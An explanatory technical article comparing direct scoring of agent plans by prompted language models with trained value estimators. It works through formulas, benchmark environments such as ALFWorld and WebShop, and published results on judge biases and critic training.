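# Can language models score their own plans? Direct scoring compared with trained value estimators

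## What does it mean to score a plan, and what is in dispute?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions in an outside environment, such as steering a robot, buying things in a web shop or playing a text game. The model has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of these agents write a plan before they act. Because a language model rarely gives the same answer twice, an agent can generate several plans and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. In direct scoring, the scorer is a language model prompted to rate the plans, without any training on how plans have turned out in that environment. A trained value estimator is a model that has learned from such outcomes, or from labels that stand in for them. Researchers disagree about how much to trust either method.

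The agent receives a task and an initial observation of its surroundings, then drafts several candidate plans, each a sequence of actions. The scorer gives every candidate a number or a rank. The agent carries out all or part of the highest-rated plan, observes what has changed, and then either stops or drafts new plans from its current state. In *SayCanPay*, Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023) distinguish offline planning, where the agent completes the whole plan before acting, from online planning, where it alternates between choosing an action and taking it. The scorer of an offline plan has to foresee every step without seeing the results of any.

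### Reward and value

The environment is everything outside the agent that reacts to its actions. The agent learns about the environment's current state through observations, which usually show only part of it. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has seen and done so far. The reward is a number that the environment returns to mark success, often 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and observations during a run, while a plan that hasn't been carried out lists only actions.

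Value is the reward to expect from some point onward if the agent follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;h_t=h,\ \pi\right]$$

Here *h* is the history up to step *t*, π is the policy, *r* is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over everything that is random or unknown.

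If γ is 1 and the reward is pass or fail, the sum is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, so its average is the probability of success. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) uses this interpretation. It holds only roughly when γ is below 1, because a late success counts for less than an early one. For a written plan, the policy is to carry out the steps in order, and the plan's value is the probability that doing so completes the task.

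### A plate, a sink and a cabinet

The running example is the task of putting a clean plate in a cabinet. It fits a goal template from *ALFWorld* by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), a household game in which the agent types commands such as "go to", "take", "open" and "clean", and reads a line of text in reply. Objects start in random places. As Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, the agent cannot see what a drawer or a countertop holds until it goes there. Suppose a planner offers three candidate plans.

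| Candidate | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unwashed plan | Visit each place in turn until a plate turns up; take it; go to the cabinet; open it; put the plate inside | Fails in every kitchen |
| Searching plan | Visit each place in turn until a plate turns up; take it; clean it at the sink; go to the cabinet; open it; put the plate inside | Succeeds wherever there is a plate to find |
| Guessing plan | Go to the countertop; take the plate; clean it at the sink; go to the cabinet; open it; put the plate inside | Succeeds only if the plate is on the countertop |

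If the plate is equally likely to be in any of five places, the unwashed plan has a value of 0, the searching plan 1 and the guessing plan 0.2. The 0.2 is an average over kitchens. In any single kitchen the guessing plan either works or fails, and its text is the same either way.

The ranking also depends on what earns reward. Shridhar and colleagues report a partial-credit measure alongside plain success. Under partial credit, a task like this one has three conditions: clean some object, put a plate in the cabinet, and put a clean plate in the cabinet. The unwashed plan always meets one condition, so it earns a third. The guessing plan earns full credit in one kitchen out of five and nothing in the rest, so it averages 0.2 under either measure. The unwashed plan therefore ranks above the guessing plan under partial credit but below it under plain success. Without information about which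 measure applies, a scorer cannot order the two plans reliably, however accurately it models kitchens.

### Plans, next actions and finished trajectories

Papers use "scoring a plan" for tasks that differ in how much the scorer gets to see.

The hardest of them is to judge a plan that nobody has executed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), for example, the plan-quality judge is a language model that receives the user's goal, the list of available tools and the initial plan. Its prompt forbids it to use actions, tool outputs, error messages or the final answer, so it has to predict how the environment might respond.

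Other systems score the next action partway through a run. The scorer then has real observations up to that point and has to predict only what follows. Once the agent has walked to the countertop, it can see whether the plate is there, so the scorer doesn't have to predict that. The value of the guessing plan changes from 0.2 to 1 if the plate is in view, or to 0 if it is not.

Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), measures how well evaluators judge plans after they have been carried out. The evaluators read the tool definitions, the conversation and the full trajectory, including the output of each tool call, and compare two trajectories that share the same starting state and user request.

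Judging a finished run is easier than judging a plan because the run includes the environment's responses. When an ALFWorld command fails, the game replies "Nothing happens". A judge that reads this reply straight after "take plate" can detect that the guess was wrong, even with no other information about the kitchen. Given only the plan, the same judge must predict whether the guess will be right. It could therefore score finished runs of the guessing plan perfectly and still do no better than chance at predicting which kitchens the plan will work in. A high score on trajectories is evidence of careful reading, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on plans that have not been run.

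How much easier it is depends on the kind of mistake. The flaw in the unwashed plan is visible in its text, and carrying out the plan reveals almost nothing more, because every command succeeds. Even a full record is not always enough to judge a plan, because in some environments part of what determines the reward never appears on the agent's screen.

Research on mathematical reasoning needs separate treatment. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scorers used there into process reward models, which rate unfinished chains of reasoning, and outcome reward models, which rate only the end result. This division resembles the one between scoring next actions and scoring finished trajectories. But in the work the survey reviews, the "environment" is the growing text itself, and each step fully determines the next state. A scorer can therefore fail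 through bad reasoning, but not because an object's location is hidden from it, as when a plate is in a closed drawer.

### The test environments

Six simulated environments recur in the research, and they differ in what a scorer would need to know.

ALFWorld has six types of household task spread over 120 rooms. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. One set has 140 tasks in rooms that also appear in training, with objects moved around, and the other has 134 tasks in rooms that do not. This makes ALFWorld well suited to testing whether a trained scorer works in unfamiliar rooms.

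VirtualHome covers similar tasks in a 3D simulator. For *VirtualHome* (2018), Puig, Ra and colleagues had crowd workers write everyday activities as programs, with steps like "walk to television" and "switch on television". They collected 2,821 programs, averaging 11.6 steps each. Hazra and colleagues counted about 150 possible actions at each step. They also had to check by hand whether executed plans met the goal, so success figures from VirtualHome depend partly on human judgement.

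BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a flat grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and locked doors. It has 19 levels of rising difficulty and a program that checks whether the agent has followed its instruction. Instructions leave steps out, so "pick up the ball" may require finding a key first. In the original, the agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. Hazra and colleagues instead begin with a sentence or two listing what each room contains and which doors are locked, which removes most of the uncertainty about where things are. Two results on BabyAI may therefore concern quite different problems.

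Ravens, introduced in *Transporter Networks* (2020), simulates ten tasks for a robot arm with a suction gripper above a table. Work on language-model planners has used text versions of two of them: a form of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and placing blocks in bowls of a stated colour. All the objects are visible, and the difficulty is in ordering the moves.

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. Each purchase receives a grade from 0 to 1, which is the share of requirements the product meets, multiplied by a factor that penalises the wrong type of product. Each attribute, each option and the price limit counts as one requirement. A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit therefore has four requirements, and a product of the right type that lacks only one attribute earns 0.75. The shopper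 cannot see the attribute list used for grading and has to infer it from the product pages.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks from the primary-school science curriculum, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity, set in a text world of ten connected locations. At each step, an agent can choose from roughly 200,000 combinations of action and object, most of them meaningless. The benchmark scores agents from 0 to 1, gives credit for subgoals, and reserves some substances, animals and plants for testing.

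### From SayCan to the dispute

An early system used both kinds of score at once. Ahn and colleagues built SayCan for a kitchen robot, having noticed that a language model asked about a spilled drink may well suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Their robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step the language model supplies the likelihood of each description as the next line of the plan. A value function, which reinforcement learning has trained on the robot's successes and failures, supplies the probability that the skill will work from the current state. SayCan multiplies them:

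$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = p(\text{description}\mid\text{instruction, steps so far})\times p(\text{skill succeeds}\mid\text{current state})$$

The robot performs the skill with the highest product, adds its description to the text, and repeats until "done" has the highest product. The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gave it.

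Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and asked human raters whether the chosen skills would achieve each one. The raters approved 84% of SayCan's plans, compared with 67% of plans chosen by the language model's likelihood alone. In a third variant, the language model wrote freely and each line was then matched to the nearest skill. Raters approved 74% of those plans, so the value function adds between 10 and 17 percentage points. The gain was largest on eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where approval rose from 18% to 64%, or from two plans to seven.

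These figures are weaker evidence against direct scoring than they seem. SayCan's language model received no description of the scene, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing training from the effect of missing information. SayCan's value function also estimates only whether a skill will work now. Each step of the unwashed plan would pass that test, so only the language model's score could count against the plan.

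The dispute in its present form comes from Tian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Critic*. They divide earlier planners that use a scorer into two groups and criticise both. Direct scoring, they write, "lacks environmental priors and introduces scoring errors". They say that estimators trained in advance on expert data need a lot of resources and generalise badly to situations outside that data. They make both criticisms in a single sentence, without measurements to support either, and they are promoting an alternative called CoPiC, whose critic learns from the agent's own attempts as it goes. Their objection to trained estimators is therefore to the fixed expert data, not to training itself.

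"Environmental priors" here means knowledge of which actions are possible in a particular environment, what they do, where things are and what earns reward. General knowledge can be wrong about all of these. Shridhar and colleagues point out that the text version of ALFWorld may let an agent put a large pot in a microwave, while the 3D version of the same room does not. A scorer with good common sense would reject a plan that works in the text game, a mistake that training on outcomes could correct.

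No scorer could learn from experience of the environment where the plate is today. Kumar and colleagues wrote a model of ALFWorld by hand, using knowledge of the game's engine, and it starts with equal probabilities for every place an object could be. In the five-place kitchen, the most accurate score for the guessing plan is still 0.2, and the plan's failure would not be evidence of a gap in the scorer's knowledge. They also observe that objects in ScienceWorld turn up in a much narrower range of places. A scorer can therefore learn more about location from experience there, which gives a trained estimator more room to outperform a prompted model.

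Some people who build trained estimators share the complaint about them. Hazra and colleagues say the main limitations of their own system are that it needs expert trajectories and adapts poorly to unfamiliar data. One remedy they propose is to have large language models do more of the scoring, because these generalise better than the small models they trained.

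## How does a language model score a plan without being trained for it?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Direct scoring derives a plan's score either from those probabilities or from a verdict the model writes. Wei and colleagues note that a system whose planner also acts as evaluator relies less on outside data and has no separate model to maintain. The methods differ in what their scores estimate and in the kinds of errors they make.

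### The likelihood of the plan's text

The cheapest score needs no question at all. The model reads the task followed by the plan, and the scorer adds up the log-probabilities of the plan's tokens:

$$\ell(\text{plan})=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(w_j\mid \text{task},\,w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the *j*th of the plan's *n* tokens. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model, given the task, would write exactly this plan, with no correction for length. SayCan's language-model term is a likelihood of this kind for a single skill. The agent in *SAC-GLAM* (2024) computes the same sum for every available action, then applies a softmax, which turns the sums into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Reinforcement learning then improves the agent.

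Without length normalisation, a sum of log-probabilities tends to favour shorter plans, because each extra token can only lower it. Take one plan of 12 words with a total log-probability of −18 and another of 24 words with −30, counting whole words for simplicity. The first plan has the higher sum, and a softmax gives it more than 99.99% of the probability. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of words, so the scores become −1.5 and −1.25. The softmax then gives the shorter plan 44% and the longer plan 56%.

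Neither the raw sum nor the average is reliable. In the kitchen example, the raw sum lowers the searching plan's score for its washing step, unless that step makes the words after it more probable. Averaging removes this penalty but rewards predictable padding. Adding twelve filler words at −0.5 each to the shorter plan would bring its total to −24 over 24 words, an average of −1, and rank it first again.

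The deeper problem is that likelihood measures how expected the text is, while value depends on whether the plan works. Likelihood reflects value only to the extent that people tend to write down plans that succeed. The guessing plan reads naturally and may well score higher than the searching plan, although it succeeds only a fifth as often. Rewording a step also changes the likelihood, even when the robot would do the same thing.

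### Asking whether the plan is correct

A more direct method puts a question after the plan, such as "Is this plan correct?", and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities excludes the probability given to other words. If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The plan's length is no longer part of the formula, and the question is at least about whether the plan is correct.

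The LLM-based Actor-Critic, an agent built by Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, uses the same idea with the word pairs "GOOD" and "BAD" or "SUCCESS" and "FAILURE". Its score is the logarithm of the odds:

$$Q=\log\frac{P(\text{GOOD})}{P(\text{BAD})},\qquad P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-Q}}$$

*Q* is 0 when "GOOD" and "BAD" are equally likely and about 1.1 when "GOOD" is three times as likely. Dong and colleagues also tried the log-probability of "GOOD" alone, which did worse in most combinations of task and model. One reason may be that it ignores the probability of "BAD". Suppose "GOOD" has probability 0.3 and "BAD" 0.1 after one plan, while both have 0.4 after another. Scoring by "GOOD" alone ranks the second plan higher, but *Q* ranks the first higher because its odds are three to one rather than even.

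These formulas give the probability that the model will write a certain word. That equals the probability of success only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about three quarters of the plans it scores at 0.75 succeed. The prompt doesn't guarantee calibration. A bias towards "Yes" does little harm if it raises every plan's odds by the same factor, because the ranking stays the same. If the model is wrong about the environment, however, it can rank a worse plan above a better one. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing the scores with real outcomes.

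### Stated grades

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, a developer can prompt it to grade the plan in words or numbers. Some prompts first show the model a few finished runs with their outcomes, as the prompt for the critic in the agent Prospector does.

The best-known grading scheme comes from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 searches through partial solutions and grades them. One test was the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. GPT-4 proposes intermediate equations and grades each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" after trying a few continuations. If 5, 5 and 14 remain, the position is "sure" because they add up to 24. If 1, 2 and 3 remain, it is "impossible" because they are too small. The search keeps the five best positions at each of three steps. It solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while ordinary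 step-by-step reasoning solved 4%. Making 100 independent attempts at each game, and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the latter figure to 49%.

This setting suits a prompted grader because the rules are public and a little arithmetic can settle most positions. Wei and colleagues find that tree search in general works best where such reliable checks exist, as in mathematics and programming.

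Scoring worked less well on crosswords. GPT-4 judged whether each remaining clue could still be filled, and the search abandoned any position with an "impossible" clue. In one puzzle, GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". With this pruning, the search solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without it, the search reached the solutions of four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed, but submitted only one of them as its answer. The share of correct words also fell from 60% to 41.5%. The grades therefore helped overall, though they ruled out some correct solutions. Yao and colleagues argue that such grades need only be approximately helpful, but that is not enough when a wrong "impossible" grade removes the only path to the solution.

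Coarse grades also produce ties. With three grades and five candidates, at least two candidates must share a grade, and the choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as their order in a list. A finer scale helps only if the model uses all of it. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which examines the effect in clinical scoring, cites earlier studies in which language-model evaluators bunched their scores towards the middle and avoided the extremes. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues asked models to state a probability of success in WebShop, the models often answered 0.5, which leaves candidates tied if they all receive it.

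The layout of the scale matters as well. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven models grade text on scales where the top number meant "excellent", then reversed the numbers so that 1 meant "excellent". A model that follows the descriptions should reverse its numbers and give the same verdict. To separate the effect of reversal from ordinary inconsistency, they also ran the original scale twice and subtracted:

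$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Each *A* is the share of items that get the same grade in both runs, after converting reversed grades back. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its own grades but matched only 80.8% under reversal, a loss of 17 points. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%, a loss of 4 points. Of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark, 30 lost more than two points.

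The order in which a prompt lists the possible grades also affects which grade the model gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) likens a list of grade descriptions to a multiple-choice question and reports that models favour options in particular positions. When one prompt asks for grades on several criteria, such as safety and efficiency, the order of the criteria also affects the grades.

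These experiments tested the grading of text, and plans may be harder to grade. In six of the seven models that Kim and colleagues tested, reversal least affected judgements of whether a summary agreed with its source, and most affected judgements of coherence or relevance. They suggest that judgements hold up better when the model can check them against text it has been given, although they call this a hypothesis and note exceptions. If they are right, judgements of a plan for an unseen kitchen would hold up poorly, because the model has no record of the kitchen to check the plan against.

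### Votes and comparisons

Instead of grading plans separately, the model can see them together and choose. Yao and colleagues use a vote for a task in which GPT-4 must write four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. It drafts five short writing plans, reads them side by side, and names the most promising. The method repeats the vote five times and keeps the plan with the most votes:

$$s(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\text{vote}_i=p]$$

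The symbol **1** equals 1 when vote *i* goes to plan *p* and 0 otherwise, and *k* is the number of votes. GPT-4 then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. In 100 comparisons, human readers preferred the passage produced this way 41 times and the passage from a single plan 21 times, and judged the rest about equal. Of the experiments in *Tree of Thoughts*, this one comes closest to choosing among whole plans. It tests only whether the prose is coherent, and there is no environment in which a sensible plan could fail.

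A vote share estimates how often the model would choose a plan from this particular set, but it doesn't measure whether the plan is good. If all five plans leave out washing the plate, one of them will still win the vote. The model may also be biased towards plans it wrote itself.

In pairwise comparison, the model sees two candidates at a time, and their order can seriously bias its choice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test on 1,120 pairs of answers, each judged in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did not pick the same answer both times in 25.3% of pairs, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. The test shows that the bias can be large, but stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are weak evidence of its size in current systems.

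The usual precaution is to ask about each pair of plans in both orders. A simple rule then counts a verdict only if both answers agree and otherwise records a tie. At Llama3-8B's rate of agreement, fewer than a quarter of the pairs would produce a usable preference. Comparing *N* plans in both orders also takes *N*(*N* − 1) calls, so five plans need 20 calls and 20 plans need 380. A single vote over the whole list takes only one call, but repeating the same prompt doesn't remove the position bias because the plans stay in the same order.

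### Averaging several verdicts

Any of these methods can run several times. If each of *k* independent verdicts has random variance σ² around a mean that is off by *b*, then the expected squared error of their average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{s}-v)^2\right]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where *v* is the plan's true value and *s̄* the average score. More samples shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

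How much averaging helps depends on whether random error is larger than the error that repeated answers share. Yao and colleagues took five scores from 1 to 10 for the coherence of each passage, and the scores typically varied by about 0.56 points. The average of five therefore has a random error of only about 0.25. But averaging doesn't remove an error that every answer shares. A model that assumes plates are kept on countertops might put the guessing plan's chance of success at 0.9 every time, when the true value is 0.2. A hundred more samples would not bring that estimate closer to 0.2.

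The numbers assigned to a model's verbal grades can matter more than the sampling. Tree of Thoughts samples three grades for each position in the Game of 24. Suppose one position receives "sure", "impossible" and "impossible", while another receives "maybe" three times. If "sure" counts as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "impossible" as 0, the second position has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.33. If "sure" counts as 10 and "maybe" as 1, with "impossible" still 0, the first has the higher average, 3.3 to 1.

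Sampling at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, does not entirely remove the need for repeated runs. Kim and colleagues used this setting throughout, yet agreement between two identical runs ranged from 64% to 98%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Averaging helps more when the prompt changes between runs, because the changes can cancel part of the error the runs share. Xu and colleagues found that a few random reorderings of the grades reduced the error from position bias for most models, though agreement with human raters improved mainly for the models with a strong bias. Kim and colleagues averaged the grades from the normal and reversed scales. On benchmarks where the judge must identify the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, by up to about three percentage points. Some of this gain may come from breaking ties, since the mean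 of two whole-number grades can fall between whole numbers. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that no correction it tested eliminated position bias, and that settings that worked well in one case did not always work as well in others.

### Imagined outcomes

All the methods so far ask the model to judge a plan from its text. A more elaborate approach has it first predict what would happen. The LLM-based Actor-Critic does this at every step of a run:

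1. The language model proposes several next actions, each with a probability π.
2. A second use of a language model predicts the next few actions and observations after each proposal.
3. The critic reads the history, the proposal and the imagined continuation, and computes *Q* from the probabilities of "GOOD" and "BAD".
4. The agent reweights the proposals and takes the one with the highest weight.

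The reweighting rule is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{\alpha Q(a)}=\pi(a)\left(\frac{P(\text{GOOD})}{P(\text{BAD})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The new probabilities exactly maximize the average *Q* minus 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far they have moved from the old probabilities. When α is 0, the critic has no effect on the agent's choices, and as α grows, the critic's scores come to dominate them.

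Suppose the agent is holding a dirty plate. The language model gives "go to the cabinet" a probability of 0.7 and "go to the sink" 0.3, while the critic estimates their chances of success at 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.47 and 0.3 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.2, so the agent goes to the sink. SayCan's product rule would give 0.28 and 0.24, so the agent would go to the cabinet. Odds have no upper limit, so a high estimate from the critic can outweigh the language model's first choice much more easily. This helps when the estimate is accurate, but an overestimate can lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

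The imagined continuation introduces an error of its own. The probability of success should average over everything that might happen:

$$P(\text{success}\mid h,a)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid h,a)\,P(\text{success}\mid h,a,u)$$

Here *h* is the history, *a* the action and *u* a possible continuation. Dong and colleagues generate one continuation for each action, to save time. In the five-place kitchen, the model will score the guessing plan near 1 if that continuation puts the plate on the countertop and near 0 if it leaves the countertop empty, but not near 0.2. Averaging over several continuations would help if the model generates each location about as often as it really occurs.

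With small models of seven or eight billion parameters, the agent beat the other methods in the comparison, both in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms and in a text version of BabyAI. In most settings, it also beat a standard agent running on GPT-4. It performed worse without the critic, without the imagined continuations, or when it followed the critic alone. Dong and colleagues also checked whether *Q* tracks progress. *Q* rose over time in successful ALFWorld runs, with an average correlation of 0.34, and fell in failed runs, at −0.41. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because later scores draw on more real observations, while choosing an action requires the score to distinguish between alternatives at the same step.

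Before each decision, the agent writes a short reflection on its earlier steps, such as a note that it has found the right object and that the step was good. The model that writes these reflections was fine-tuned on a few trajectories from the environment, which makes the method harder to count as direct scoring. Results from WebShop suggest that the reflections matter a great deal.

| Variant of the agent in WebShop | CodeLlama-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
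|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections but no critic | 21% (0.574) | 46% (0.656) | 39% (0.656) | 31% (0.629) |
| Critic states a probability in words | 27% (0.564) | 29% (0.698) | 33% (0.645) | 24% (0.633) |
| Full agent, critic uses log-odds | 32% (0.584) | 46% (0.724) | 39% (0.673) | 32% (0.630) |

The percentages are success rates, and the numbers in brackets are average rewards. Adding the log-odds critic to the reflections raised the success rate by 11 points for CodeLlama, by one point for Mistral and not at all for the other two models, although rewards rose slightly for all four. Dong and colleagues print the middle row's four success rates again for a different variant, so one set may be a copying error. The rewards differ between the two variants, and those in the middle row show a smaller advantage for log-odds over stated probabilities, with Mistral a marginal exception.

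### Scoring progress since the last step

Language models tend to give generous marks when they evaluate their own reasoning. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, propose asking for a change in the score instead of a score. Their Budget-Aware Value Tree is a search method for agents that answer questions by looking things up. After each search result arrives, the critic reads the history and the previous value, then states only how much the latest action has added:

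$$V_{\text{new}}=\Phi(V_{\text{old}}+\Delta)$$

Values run from 1 to 10, and Φ keeps them in that range. The value starts at 1, and the critic changes it after each step by Δ, a whole number from −4 to +4. The critic is prompted to be harsh and to give −1 or less when a step brings no meaningful gain. The agent answers once the value reaches 8. Even a Δ of +4 raises the starting value only to 5, so the agent needs at least two good steps before it can answer. If a step adds nothing, the agent tries a different line of enquiry. If it adds something but leaves the value below 8, the agent continues in the same direction.

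The values also decide where the agent searches next. It picks position *n* with probability

$$P(n)=\frac{V(n)^{1/r}}{\sum_m V(m)^{1/r}}$$

where *r* is the fraction of the budget that remains, in searches or in generated tokens, whichever is lower. Between two positions with values of 8 and 4, the better one has a 67% chance at the start and a 94% chance when a quarter of the budget is left. The agent explores while it can afford to and concentrates on its best lead towards the end.

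Li and colleagues tested the value tree on four sets of questions that require several linked facts. They compared it with running independent attempts up to the same search limit and taking the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B and at most five searches, the value tree matched the reference answer exactly on 33.8% of questions, compared with 19.4% for independent attempts. Independent attempts reached 33.4% when the limit was raised to 20 searches. With Qwen3-30B, the value tree reached 38.6% with five searches, while independent attempts stayed at about 29% whatever the limit.

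At ten searches, independent attempts with GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.8%, and a tree search that chose its next position at random scored 21.5%. Adding the critic's values to the tree search raised its score to 30.9%, and adding the budget rule as well raised it to 38.8%. So the prompted values carry useful information, and the budget rule accounts for nearly half of the improvement over the random tree.

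Li and colleagues adopted relative scoring to correct inflated scores, but their experiments don't show whether it does, because they never run the same tree with a critic that gives absolute scores. Small errors can also accumulate. If the critic overrates every step by one point, the score of a worthless line of enquiry will rise from 1 to 8 in seven steps. The critic also sees each action's result before scoring it, which it couldn't do for a plan that nobody has carried out.

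## How is a value estimator trained?

A value estimator learns to score from examples instead of relying on a prompt. A developer collects records of earlier attempts, labels them, and adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The meaning of the score depends on the source of the labels, the loss (the measure of misfit that training minimises), and whether the estimator reads finished trajectories or only plans.

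### Success and failure

The simplest recipe labels each logged run 1 for success or 0 for failure and minimises the cross-entropy:

$$L=-\left[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *y* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability of success. The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For a run that succeeded, it is 0.69 if the prediction was 0.5 and 4.6 if the prediction was 0.01. With enough data, an estimator minimizes its average loss by predicting the share of similar runs that succeeded. If the records include 100 attempts at the guessing plan in randomly arranged kitchens, about 20 are labeled 1, and an estimator whose only input is the plan learns to predict a value near 0.2.

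This method needs both successful and failed runs, and its probabilities apply to the agent that produced them. Each run gets a single label, so finding the step that caused a failure requires comparing many runs. The labels also omit degrees of success. If only a perfect purchase in WebShop counts as success, purchases scoring 0.75 and 0.25 both get a 0.

### Returns

A return is the reward from some point to the end of a run. Regression fits the estimator to returns by minimising the squared error (*G* − *v*)², where *G* is the return and *v* the prediction. If *G* is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the average loss is

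$$\mathbb{E}\left[(G-v)^2\right]=(v-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best *v* is *p*, as in classification. Regression can also use graded rewards and give each step its own target.

One way to get that target is to return to the same state many times, let the agent finish the task each time, and average the rewards. If the agent has an even chance of success from that state, the average has a standard error of 0.18 with eight continuations and 0.05 with a hundred. This method requires an environment that can be reset to an earlier state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that agents send emails and delete files, which they cannot undo to try again. A single outcome per state can also serve as the target, because the estimator averages out the noise over many similar states, but training then needs more states.

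Another way is to discount back from the end of a single run. Hazra and colleagues did this for the part of SayCanPay that estimates an action's long-term payoff. The last action of a successful run has a target of 1, and each earlier action has δ times the target of the next. With δ = 0.6, a four-step success gives these targets:

| Take the plate | Clean it | Go to the open cabinet | Put the plate inside |
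|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |

The targets combine the chance of success with the distance to the end, so a prediction of 0.36 could mean either certain success two steps later or a 36% chance of success with the current action.

Hazra and colleagues trained on 400 to 800 runs per environment, all of them successes by an expert planner. For negative examples, they took actions from other runs and gave them a target of 0. In one example, the task is to pick up a purple box and the negative action is "pick up green box". Training on such negatives teaches the model which actions don't fit the task, but it cannot teach the model that a sensible plan sometimes fails.

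In the five-place kitchen, an estimator trained only on successes scores the guessing plan higher than the searching plan. The guessing plan has six steps, so its first step gets 0.6⁵ = 0.078 whenever the plan works. The searching plan takes six to ten steps, depending on where the plate is, and its first step averages 0.036. Once the records include the four kitchens in five where guessing fails, the guessing plan's average falls to 0.016 and the searching plan ranks first.

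### A value belongs to a policy

Suppose an agent has just picked up the dirty plate. The value of its position is 1 if it always washes plates before putting them away, but 0.5 if it forgets half the time, even though the kitchen is the same in both cases. The score of an unfinished plan therefore depends on which agent will finish it. This matters less for a complete written plan, which leaves few choices open.

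In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 to estimate how likely a particular eight-billion-parameter model was to correctly complete partial solutions to mathematics problems. They estimated the true probabilities by having the smaller model continue from each partial solution several times. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate (0.29), and 0.164 when it did not. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained on outcomes had an error of 0.051.

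The training had two stages. In the first, the critic learned to imitate GPT-5's written evaluations, which reduced its error from 0.299 to 0.137, close to GPT-5's own. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (*G* − *v*)² for each prediction, then reduced the error to 0.051. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's difficulty to not knowing the policy. Training may also have taught the critic to use the scoring scale better, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from learning about the policy. But a mathematics problem has no hidden information, so a prompted scorer can evidently do badly even when it isn't missing any information about the environment.

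A critic's design also affects its accuracy. A conventional critic replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. In the same study, conventional critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters had much the same error, whereas critics that reasoned in writing before giving a number improved with size. The conventional critic picked the best of eight possible next passages 20.4% of the time and the reasoning critic 33.2%, compared with 12.5% by chance. Training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times the computation.

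A developer can also describe the policy in the estimator's input. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives its estimator a list of questions that a model has attempted, with the results, and the estimator predicts whether that model will answer a new question correctly. When the model changes, the developer supplies a new list instead of retraining the estimator. Across three models in training, the estimator's mean squared error was lower than an ordinary value model's for two and equal for the third. It scores only the initial question, so it can predict which tasks an agent will fail but cannot choose among plans for one task.

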